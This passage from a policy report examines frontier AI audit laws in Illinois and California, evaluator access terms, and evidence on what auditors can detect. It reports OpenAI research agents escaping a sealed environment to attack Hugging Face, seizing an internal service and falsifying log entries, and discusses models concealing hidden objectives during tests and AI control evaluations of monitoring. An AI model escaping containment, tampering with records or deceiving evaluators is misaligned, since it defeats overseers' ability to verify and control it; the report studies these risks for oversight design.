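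| Review of the risk report | Whether the evidence supported OpenAI's view of how likely it was to lose control | Problems that OpenAI's staff had not noticed or had not written down |

Compliance audits are the easiest to require now because they resemble work that accountants and safety inspectors already do. They are also the least useful against dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the framework.

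### The Illinois duty, step by step

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Illinois starts requiring a framework on the same day, so the first auditors will have almost no record of compliance with an Illinois framework to examine. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit in 2027, which would help companies find problems early, though they wouldn't have to publish the result.

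The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. But the phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from financial accounting, and nobody has written equivalent standards for frontier AI. The developer must give the auditor all the materials the audit requires, and the auditor must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules.

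Lawyers already disagree about how much the auditor has to check. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of the developer's compliance with the whole Act. DLA Piper, in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), interprets the audit requirement as covering only the section on frontier AI frameworks. On the narrower reading, an auditor might not have to check whether the company had reported all its incidents, and incident reporting is where California's law has had the most trouble. Illinois could settle what the audit covers with a one-line amendment before 2028.

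The auditor then writes a report saying whether the developer has "substantially complied". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of California's bill that also describes the Illinois one, lists what else the report must contain. The auditor must describe any material deviation and the reason for it, recommend any needed improvements, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out the framework. The report, which the lead auditor signs, must also name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain their methods and what kind of information they saw.

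An Illinois audit would have been useful in the dispute between OpenAI and the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex, which no official has publicly settled. The auditor would have had to take a position and sign it. But "substantially" and "material" both leave room for judgement, and an auditor who wants to be hired again could decide that a missing safeguard was too minor to mention.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. According to DLA Piper, officials also receive the redacted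 version, and the Act gives no state body an explicit right to the full one. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward, so a court could presumably order it to hand the report over. But the attorney general would first need a reason to request the full report, and the information that would provide one might have been redacted.

A developer that skips the audit faces the Act's usual fines.

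### California's rules for auditors

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. The laws set binding rules for auditors, but neither requires any developer to have an audit. SB 813 is explicit on this point, and its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes it as a voluntary framework. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, nonetheless calls the two laws "new audit requirements".

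*AB 1405* (2026, text from CalMatters) requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a public register by January 1, 2029. From that day, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. That almost certainly includes an audit of compliance with SB 53, but probably not a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon, unless a law requires the test. Many model evaluators could therefore work without registering.

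Registered auditors must tell the agency what standards they apply and the basis for any claims they make about their methods' accuracy. They must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Their reports must give the results, the evidence and, where appropriate, a fix for each deficiency. The reports must also list anything within the audit's scope that the auditors did not assess and any material gaps in their access. This last rule is worth copying because it lets readers tell whether an auditor found no problems or was kept from seeing them by the company.

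AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. The auditor gives it to the company.

The law's independence rules cover the obvious conflicts. An auditor may not have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, though a reasonable audit fee is allowed. It also may not audit its own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

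Earlier versions of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version forbids them to seek or accept one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and then immediately apply to the company. American securities law is stricter about the most senior jobs. An accounting firm may not audit a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit at the firm within the past year. A frontier AI law should be at least that strict, because developers are the obvious next employers for people who can evaluate frontier models.

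AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's own standards. Complaints about accountants in good standing go to the state's accountancy board. For any other auditor, the agency can investigate a complaint, remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general.

SB 813 adds a more select group of auditors called independent verification organizations. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state designates them as having shown expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in identifying the methods for doing so. By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must decide what applicants must submit, what criteria they must meet and when it will suspend or remove a designated organization. Grounds for removal include conflicts of interest,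 poor records, misleading audit reports and cybersecurity lapses. A designated organization may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

Each organization must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its own methods, governance and funding. The report doesn't have to include anything it found about a model.

SB 813 changed so much that descriptions written before September 2026 are often wrong about the final law. According to the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the first version had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits. Legislators replaced this with a state commission. The July 2026 text had the commission write two sets of safety standards, a legal minimum and a more demanding tier, and defined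 verification organizations by their ability to judge whether a system substantially exceeded the minimum. The enacted law has no commission and no tiers, but GovBuddy's summary, printed above the enacted text, still describes the commission.

California has therefore passed rules on who is qualified to audit a model, but not on what standard the model should meet. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards, but the law doesn't require it to adopt a safety standard for models, which leaves the hardest part to a later statute.

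### State-assigned evaluators in AB 1

Under AB 1, the state, not the company, would choose the evaluators and assign them to work inside large frontier developers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary defines these as developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whereas SB 53 uses revenue. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that does not yet have much revenue.

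Developers would also have to assess the risk of catastrophe before using a frontier model in-house, not only before releasing it. Bauer-Kahan told Newsweek that she wanted models "independently evaluated at every step". Her summary leaves out how the state would choose and pay the evaluators, although the bill has a section on their logistics. Mowshowitz strongly endorses AB 1 but expects legislators to fix some technical problems in it. He reports that it carries out the recommendations of the Newsom administration's November report and goes further in places. The attorney general is a sponsor, and several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have praised the bill in a personal capacity.

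Nuclear power offers a precedent. Since the late 1970s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own full-time inspectors at American power plants. They can go almost anywhere on the site, and they report to the government. The commission moves them on after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff. It recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates. In the decades since the program began, the inspectors have not taken over the running of the plants, which is a common worry about embedding outsiders.

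An evaluator working inside OpenAI could have seen the warnings as they arose, but OpenAI's own staff were there too, and nobody connected what separate teams had seen in May and July. An embedded evaluator would therefore need access to alerts from every team that works with frontier models, and a way to contact the state directly.

### Anthropic's terms for evaluators

In 2024 Anthropic wanted industry, government and academics to develop outside testing by trial and error before a law required it. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling in an essay for mandatory third-party testing of models above a computing threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic published a policy framework alongside the essay, and the Assembly committee's analysis quotes the framework's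 terms for evaluators at length.

Within six months of enactment, each covered developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would have no financial interest in the developer, and the individuals doing the review would be free of major conflicts of interest. They would receive:

- the full text of the developer's latest risk report and system cards;
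- access to its most capable models;
- reasonable answers to relevant questions about the models, their safeguards and the likelihood of catastrophe.

The evaluator would then publish its own review of the risk report. It would judge how complete and rigorous the report was, and state any disagreement with the main claims, especially the overall level of each risk. It would also assess whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate and whether they hid anything important. Evaluators could not copy, keep or disclose confidential information such as a model's design or size. Otherwise they would generally be free to publish, including criticism of how the developer behaved during the review.

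Anthropic's terms are better than the Illinois arrangement in one important respect, because the evaluator publishes its findings and can object to the company's redactions. In Illinois the company edits the auditor's report before anyone else sees it. Anthropic's terms are weaker on access. The company would decide what counts as a relevant question and a reasonable answer, at least until someone challenged it, and the terms don't mention a right to interview staff or inspect internal logs. An evaluator with only the risk report and the model could not have learned that OpenAI's agents had taken over an internal service on July 5 unless OpenAI mentioned it.

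Anthropic would be subject to these rules, so it has reason to prefer terms it can accept. But it published them when it could have kept asking for more time, and they go further than any frontier AI law in force.

### Who appoints the auditor, and who pays

The existing laws and proposals differ on nearly every design choice. The table includes the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that a Republican and a Democrat in Congress released in June 2026.

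| | Who chooses the auditor | How often | What the auditor judges | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Yearly | Compliance and internal controls | Public and state, after the developer's redactions |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an audit | No set interval | Controls needed to comply with state law, or the risks of a system | Developer |
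| California AB 1 (bill) | State | Continuing presence | Oversight of the developer from inside | State oversight |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Developer, from federally licensed auditors | Twice a year, with ongoing verification | Compliance, and whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | Federal centre, which publishes combined findings |
| Anthropic's framework | Developer | "Regularly" | Models, safeguards and the developer's risk report | Public, from the evaluator |

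The federal draft is unusual in having the auditor judge whether a company's framework is adequate. The auditor would therefore identify a company that faithfully followed its plan but had committed to almost nothing in it. The draft also gives auditors access to unredacted materials, personnel and records.

An auditor that the company chooses has a reason to be lenient. This incentive is stronger in AI than in accounting, where a large firm has thousands of clients and can lose one without much harm. An organization that evaluates frontier models may have only about five possible clients, and each knows how it treated the others. SB 813 forbids a designated organization to accept payment that depends on its findings, but the company can still hire a different one the next year. A field experiment with pollution auditors in India supports this concern.

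State assignment removes that pressure, but an agency may not know which auditors are good, and it would draw on the same few people as the companies. Legislators could combine the two Californian approaches, with the state designating qualified organizations under SB 813 and then assigning them to developers at random for a fixed term. However, the criteria for designation are due by January 2028, the same month an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect. Unless the agency works faster than SB 813 requires, AB 1 will need a way to appoint evaluators provisionally.

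Free resources from a company can compromise an evaluator even if it charges no fee. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR conducted the investigation using a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. There is no evidence that this changed its findings. But an investigator who depends on a company's generosity can't easily insist on asking questions the company doesn't want asked.

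Anthropic suggests paying evaluators with government funding or from a pool that no single developer controls. Illinois and New York already divide the cost of administering their laws among large developers, so a legislature could raise the money in the same way. The companies would still pay, but they couldn't stop paying an evaluator they disliked.

### When to check, and what to keep secret

A yearly audit works well for checking records, because the auditor can look back over the whole year, but it is a poor way to catch a danger that develops quickly. About 46 days passed between the late-May warning at OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor who spent one randomly chosen day a year at the company would have had about a 13 percent chance of being there during that period, and one who came twice a year about 25 percent. Either auditor could have reconstructed the events afterwards,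 but only one who was there continuously could reliably have caught them in time.

Model evaluations should be timed to how models are developed and used rather than to fixed dates. Many proposals require a test before release, which protects the public from a dangerous product and gives the company a strong reason to cooperate. But that test would not have been required for OpenAI's unreleased research model, which did most of the damage in July. AB 1 requires risk assessment before internal use, which fits the events of 2026 better. This is also more expensive, because companies use far more models internally than they release. Legislators could limit the cost by requiring a full outside evaluation only when a model is substantially more capable than the last one evaluated, or when the company gives it much more freedom to act.

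A law needs separate redaction rules for the public and the state. If a report describes how a model could help someone build a weapon, or how to steal the model's weights, the public version needs cuts. The case for cuts is much weaker when the reader is a state agency that can store documents securely. An audit provision dropped from SB 53 would have sent the results to the attorney general. The next law could give the state the full report, let the company propose cuts to the public version, and have the auditor say in that version whether any cut changed the report's meaning.

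### The trade associations' objections

Four business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, objected to AB 1405 partly on the grounds that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession. They argued that an auditor's independence mattered even more than its third-party status, and that auditors needed recognised qualifications, duties of confidentiality, legal consequences for misconduct, and clear standards that courts and the public could rely on. Similar doubts may explain why audit requirements have struggled to pass in California. Earlier versions of at least four AI bills there, including ones on health care and companion chatbots, required audits, but none of those requirements had become law by July 2026.

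Much of this objection is right, but AB 1405 and SB 813 address a good part of it by setting rules on independence, qualifications and misconduct. More than 200 researchers and evaluators also signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators, as Johnson reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

But two of the same groups then objected to the commission that would have written the standards. The Chamber argued that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to set standards for every industry that uses AI, and asked whether the commission would follow the state's normal rulemaking process. TechNet warned that a Californian definition of exceptional safety would add to a patchwork of state rules, since Ohio and Connecticut had their own proposals. The Alliance for Secure AI replied that a standing commission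 could update technical requirements that would go out of date in a statute. Legislators removed the commission and told the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in its final vote. The compromise resolved the objections to the commission, but it also removed most of the bill's answer to the objection about standards.

Safety audits work best when auditors have defined expectations to check against, according to an expert quoted by CIO Dive. That is a reason to write expectations, but only a weak reason to postpone all audits until they are complete. In 1933, Congress required independent accountants to certify the accounts of companies selling new shares. The American accounting profession issued its first formal statement on auditing procedure in 1939, after the drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have reported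 millions of dollars' worth of inventory that did not exist. Its auditors had never gone to count it. Mandatory audits created the demand for standards, and the McKesson failure shaped much of their content. Frontier AI audits will probably produce weak reports in their first years too, so a law should make it easy to tighten the rules without a new vote.

The groups' concern for confidentiality is also reasonable, especially because every outsider with access to a frontier model gives thieves another way to steal it. An outsider can also cause an accident, as in Anthropic's three cases, where an evaluator had left a test environment online. The better rules address these risks. Illinois makes auditors follow the developer's security protocols, California can remove a verification organization for lapses in cybersecurity, and Anthropic would forbid evaluators to copy or keep confidential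 material. If evaluators worked on the company's premises and equipment, as embedded evaluators could, little material would need to leave the building. A company could still use security as an excuse to withhold something embarrassing, so the law should let it control how an evaluator sees a document but not let it refuse to show the document.

Cost is a weak objection to requiring audits of the companies these laws cover. The Business Software Alliance raised it in 2025, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*. The $400,000 of model access that METR used is less than a tenth of 1 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. Even if staff and legal fees made a full audit ten times as expensive, it would still cost under 1 percent of that revenue. Illinois's fine for skipping an audit is at most $1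 million for a first violation, which could be less than a thorough one costs.

Cost may matter more to the auditors. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the state's estimate that the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the bill. The bill lets the agency charge registration fees up to the reasonable cost of administering the law. If 50 auditors registered and shared $5 million equally, each would owe $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small nonprofit that knows how to test frontier models might decide not to register. The agency can prevent this by scaling fees to an auditor's income.

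## Can auditors find what matters? The evidence

An audit law's usefulness depends on what its auditors can find. What they find depends on what a company lets them see, who controls their pay, how skilled they are and what standards they apply. Illinois's first compulsory audits are more than a year away, so the best evidence comes from laboratory simulations, an outside investigation at OpenAI, and older audit systems for factories and hiring software.

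### How much of a model auditors need to see

At the lowest level of access, an auditor sends a model questions and reads its answers. With deeper access, the auditor can also see the probabilities the model gave to different words, or its activations, which are the numbers that pass between its layers as it produces an answer. Companies resist deeper access because it could expose trade secrets and private data.

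Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much auditors benefit from deeper access to a model. They simulated three kinds of audit with known answers, using a probe, a small neural network trained for each task, as the auditor. They varied how many of the model's layers the probe could access, how many queries it could use, and how many parameters it had, using parameter count as a stand-in for the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times to separate the effect of these resources from luck.

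| | Measuring fairness | Detecting manipulated answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the auditor | How large is the gap between the model's average predictions for two groups? | Does the reported answer come from the query the auditor sent, or from another input? | Did the model lie in its reply? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers, which sort inputs into two categories | 1,500 small classifiers | Four downloadable language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
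| Queries available | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | From 100 up to 3,000 for each model |
| Parameters in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | More queries and a larger probe | Deeper access | Access to one layer of activations |

Access mattered least for measuring fairness. A fairness gap is the difference between two averages of a model's outputs, so the outputs contain everything the auditor needs. More queries make those averages more precise. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1.

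But when the simulated developer cheated, a probe that saw only predictions could do no better than guess, however many queries it had. The developer answered a query with the model's response to a similar input that had produced the opposite prediction. A "yes" or "no" looks the same whichever input it came from, but the model's inner layers keep traces of the input it actually processed. An auditor who can see those layers can notice that the response doesn't match the query.

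Goyal and colleagues scored this audit by how well the probe separated manipulated answers from honest ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On average, access to the model's raw numerical score raised this measure by 0.08, the layer nearest the output by another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05. With full access, the average probe reached about 0.69, so it still confused many honest and manipulated answers. Going beyond about 100 queries per model helped little.

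The results for lie detection were mixed. The probe was trained on replies from language models told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. Access to activations from the layer nearest the output raised its score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data partly made up for having no activations. With 3,000 transcripts and no activations, the probe scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 it reached with 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it reached 0.98.

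Those scores fell sharply when the researchers tested the same probes on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, where models facing a potentially harmful request gave a different answer from their usual one, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Deeper access made that result worse, probably because it helped the probes learn quirks of their training examples. An auditor looking for deception in a frontier model would face the same problem, because nobody can supply examples of every way it might lie.

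The exact numbers are a poor guide to frontier models. The small classifiers took five inputs and had fewer than 1,000 parameters. The language models were much closer to real products, but their lies came from a test collection that included the right answers, which a working auditor wouldn't have. A better auditing method might also achieve more with the same resources. But two of the reasons behind the results don't depend on a model's size. An auditor who wants to measure a model's outputs needs only those outputs, but they aren't enough to prove which input, or which model, produced them.

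A law should therefore match access to the purpose of the audit. An evaluator testing whether a model can hack may gain more from a large computing budget than from access to the model's activations. If the developer might tamper with the evidence, the evaluator needs to see inside the model or run it independently. Goyal and colleagues make a similar recommendation, and suggest that auditors and companies could trade one resource for another when a company refuses deep access.

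### What outsiders could examine at OpenAI

The simulations did not test access to logs, documents or staff, which mattered more in the most important outside investigation so far. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company let three outsiders study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms.

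| | Terms of the investigation |
|---|---|
| Investigators | Two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, under contract to METR |
| Days worked at OpenAI | Six, in three visits between July 29 and August 16 |
| Activity they could examine | June 26 to July 13; nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from July 7 or later |
| Questions | Seven, agreed in advance |
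| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts, a copy of the agents' messages, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Access to the main model | None |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work |
| Payment | No fee; free use of OpenAI's models |

Mission Local wrote that OpenAI limited the investigators to examining 18 days of activity. They spent only six days at the company doing so.

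The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the design of the test contributed. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, or whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were any good. The earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure were also off limits.

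These exclusions ruled out most of what a compliance audit would cover. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* accurately describes the work as an assessment of "model behavior". Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had said almost nothing about OpenAI's organizational failures. Before the investigation began, METR had published a list of questions such an inquiry might cover. The agreed terms omitted three of them: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior.

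Even within these limits, extra visits let the investigators see much more evidence. The original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in the evidence, the company invited the investigators back and eventually gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, partly overlapping the first set. Had the work ended as planned, they would have seen less than a quarter of the transcripts they finally reviewed. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the visits, but it could have refused. An audit law could give auditors the right to request more records and return when the first set is incomplete.

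The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on the company to find what they asked for. To test how complete their transcripts were, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to its sender. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered more than 90 percent of the relevant message activity. They also estimated that over 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified, though they found no large-scale tampering. A law could require developers to keep logs that the models under audit cannot change.

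OpenAI's control over publication also did some harm. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased others and stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. Readers learn much more from that statement than they would from unexplained redactions.

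METR also disclosed that its staff worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They said this worry affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. Any evaluator who relies on invitations will face the same pressure, even without taking a fee. A legal right to investigate would remove much of it.

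### Who should choose and pay the auditor

The best test of whether paying auditors differently makes them more honest took place in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose its certification if caught filing inaccurate reports.

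Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their trial covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They chose roughly half at random for the new system, which ran for two years, and left the others to hire auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

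- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the real cost of the work;
- independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut that to about 6 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so finding better auditors doesn't fully explain the improvement. Average pollution from the plants also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much readings usually vary, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

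Low prices were another warning sign. Plants that hired their own auditors paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported. Frontier AI laws could require auditors to disclose their fees and hours, since a very cheap audit may be incomplete.

The trial supports taking the choice of auditor away from the company, but it can't show how much that change achieved on its own, because the researchers introduced the reforms together. They argue that each reform protects the others. Without repeat measurements, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep winning business. Auditors on a low fixed fee would be tempted to skip the work.

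American accounting has adopted only part of this package. A public oversight board has inspected auditors' work since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. In the 2023 inspections, the board's staff found that about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence for some part of the auditor's opinion. The board deliberately selects riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

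A pollution reading is also easier to check than an opinion about AI risk, because a second engineer can measure the same pipe again. A state could still ask another evaluator to rerun a random sample of tests on a saved copy of the model, or to confirm that a safeguard was running on a particular day. Disagreements about how likely a catastrophe is would need expert review. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or disconnect its electricity, so an honest report had serious consequences. Under the American frontier laws, an honest audit might lead to a fine that would barely affect a large developer.

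### What happens without a clear standard

Gujarat's auditors measured pollution against a legal limit, but New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits without setting a limit on how much bias is allowed. The law, which took effect in July 2023, makes employers that use certain automated hiring tools commission a yearly independent audit for racial and gender bias and publish a summary.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that, five months later, 155 students checked 391 employers for these audits and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Nobody could tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have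 different duties, depending on how they described their hiring process.

When companies decide for themselves whether a law applies to them, outsiders can't tell an exempt company from one that is ignoring the law. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. Frontier AI laws avoid some of it because computing power and revenue are easier to define than the influence of a hiring score. But companies don't always publish how much computing power they used. New York State and Illinois will at least require large frontier developers to identify themselves to the state.

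*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) draws on 44 reports, covering 116 audits, found by early November 2024. The researchers found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry survey reported that more than 98 percent used software to track applicants. Not all such software falls under the law, so the gap doesn't measure violations. Finding and extracting the audits took hundreds of hours, partly because the city kept no public collection. Some employers or auditors had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address.

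The reports can also hide disparities when applicants' demographic data is missing. American employment regulators often use a rule of thumb that each group's success rate should be at least four-fifths of the most successful group's. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's rate just meets the rule. Suppose another 20 women applied without stating their sex and none advanced. Counting them would lower the women's rate to one-third, which is only two-thirds of the men's. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often have concealed results below the four-fifths mark.

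Employers also had a reason not to publish bad results. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum penalty at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case could cost far more. An employer whose audit revealed a serious problem might therefore save money by breaking the audit law. Nearly all the published audits passed the four-fifths test, which could mean that the tools were fair or that employers with worse results didn't publish them. A frontier AI law could avoid this problem by requiring the auditor to send its report directly to the state.

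The city's enforcement was weak as well. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement was "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The Comptroller's team found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies the city had examined, where the city had found only one, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, a vendor's summary.

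Illinois avoids some of these mistakes by requiring developers to file their audit reports with the state, but it too gives auditors no fixed safety standard to apply.

### What behavioral tests cannot prove

Better standards won't help if no test can show whether a model meets them. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that for some of the most serious risks, tests that look only at what a model does already can't show this. An evaluator can confirm that a model is able to write working attack code by watching it do so. But such tests can't show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals its objective whenever it appears to be in a test will produce the same results as a model that doesn't have one.

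Volkswagen's diesel cars had a simpler version of the same problem. For years their software recognized official emissions tests and cut pollution during them, so laboratory results looked clean. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. AI evaluators can likewise make tests resemble normal work, but a capable model may notice differences they miss. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models could tell a test from real use.

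Even a model that hides nothing can do something dangerous too rarely for a test to catch. Suppose evaluators run n independent tests and see no failures. To find the highest failure rate p that would still give a clean result 5 percent of the time, they solve:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. That may be acceptable for a chatbot's spelling mistakes, but at that rate 20,000 agents would produce about 20 failures, and METR reports that OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of how people will use the model, which is often untrue.

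Seth and Sankarapu want laws to limit how much weight behavioral tests can carry and to give evaluators more evidence from inside models. One study they cite used probes on a model's activations to catch 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Even with that accuracy, most warnings would be false if lies were rare. If 1 in 10,000 replies were deceptive, the probe would catch nearly all of the 100 lies in a million replies but also flag about 10,000 honest replies, so only about 1 percent of its warnings would be right. The probes that Goyal and colleagues tested did much worse on unfamiliar lies. Seth and Sankarapu accept that methods for reading a model's internals aren't mature enough to fill the gap left by behavioral tests.

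Seth and Sankarapu overstate what the laws demand, at least in California. SB 53 requires a company to assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and explain how it manages them. It doesn't require proof that the model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu's most useful point is that a company can satisfy a law without anyone being able to verify its safety claims. A legislator should not let a company present a test that found no deception as proof that the model is not deceptive.

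A law can avoid part of the problem by requiring tests of whether a company's safeguards would work even if the model tried to defeat them. Researchers at Redwood Research developed this approach, called AI control. Evaluators play the role of a hostile model, or instruct a model to behave like one, and measure how often it gets past the company's monitoring and isolation. They don't need to determine the model's actual intentions. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, evaluators could have used such a test to look for ways out of the supposedly sealed environment, without knowing what the agents would try to do once outside.

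This seems the best answer to Seth and Sankarapu, but the safeguards will look stronger than they are if the real model is better at attacking them than the evaluators or the model they used. The evidence is most convincing while human experts can still devise attacks as good as the model's. A law could require companies to show that their evaluators had a realistic chance of breaking the safeguards, and to repeat the test when a much more capable model arrives.

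### Finding enough skilled auditors, and paying for them

METR's investigation shows how demanding this work has become. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so three people couldn't read them all. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze most of the material, and it produced more than a thousand pages. The model missed a large amount of data in one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to accept the attacking agents' view of what they were doing.

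GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the intrusion, so the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them, though they saw no specific sign that it had. Future auditors could repeat important parts of the analysis with another company's model, but the audited company would object to sending its secrets to a competitor. Auditors could avoid this by running a downloadable model on the audited company's premises, though it might be somewhat less capable.

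There are few established evaluators to choose from. Seth and Sankarapu name four outside evaluators with working access arrangements at leading companies: METR, Apollo Research, FAR.AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The list isn't complete, and other firms could enter once laws create demand. By comparison, Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of its trial. Even for New York City's much simpler hiring audits, three firms produced over half of the published reports, according to AI Audits USA. When a state assigns evaluators at random, a small pool also makes it harder to replace one that has a conflict of interest.

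METR's bill for computing gives some idea of what a serious investigation costs. The $400,000 worth of free model access covered only six days and no salaries. A team that worked at that pace for 250 days a year would use nearly $17 million worth:

$400,000 ÷ 6 × 250 ≈ $16.7 million

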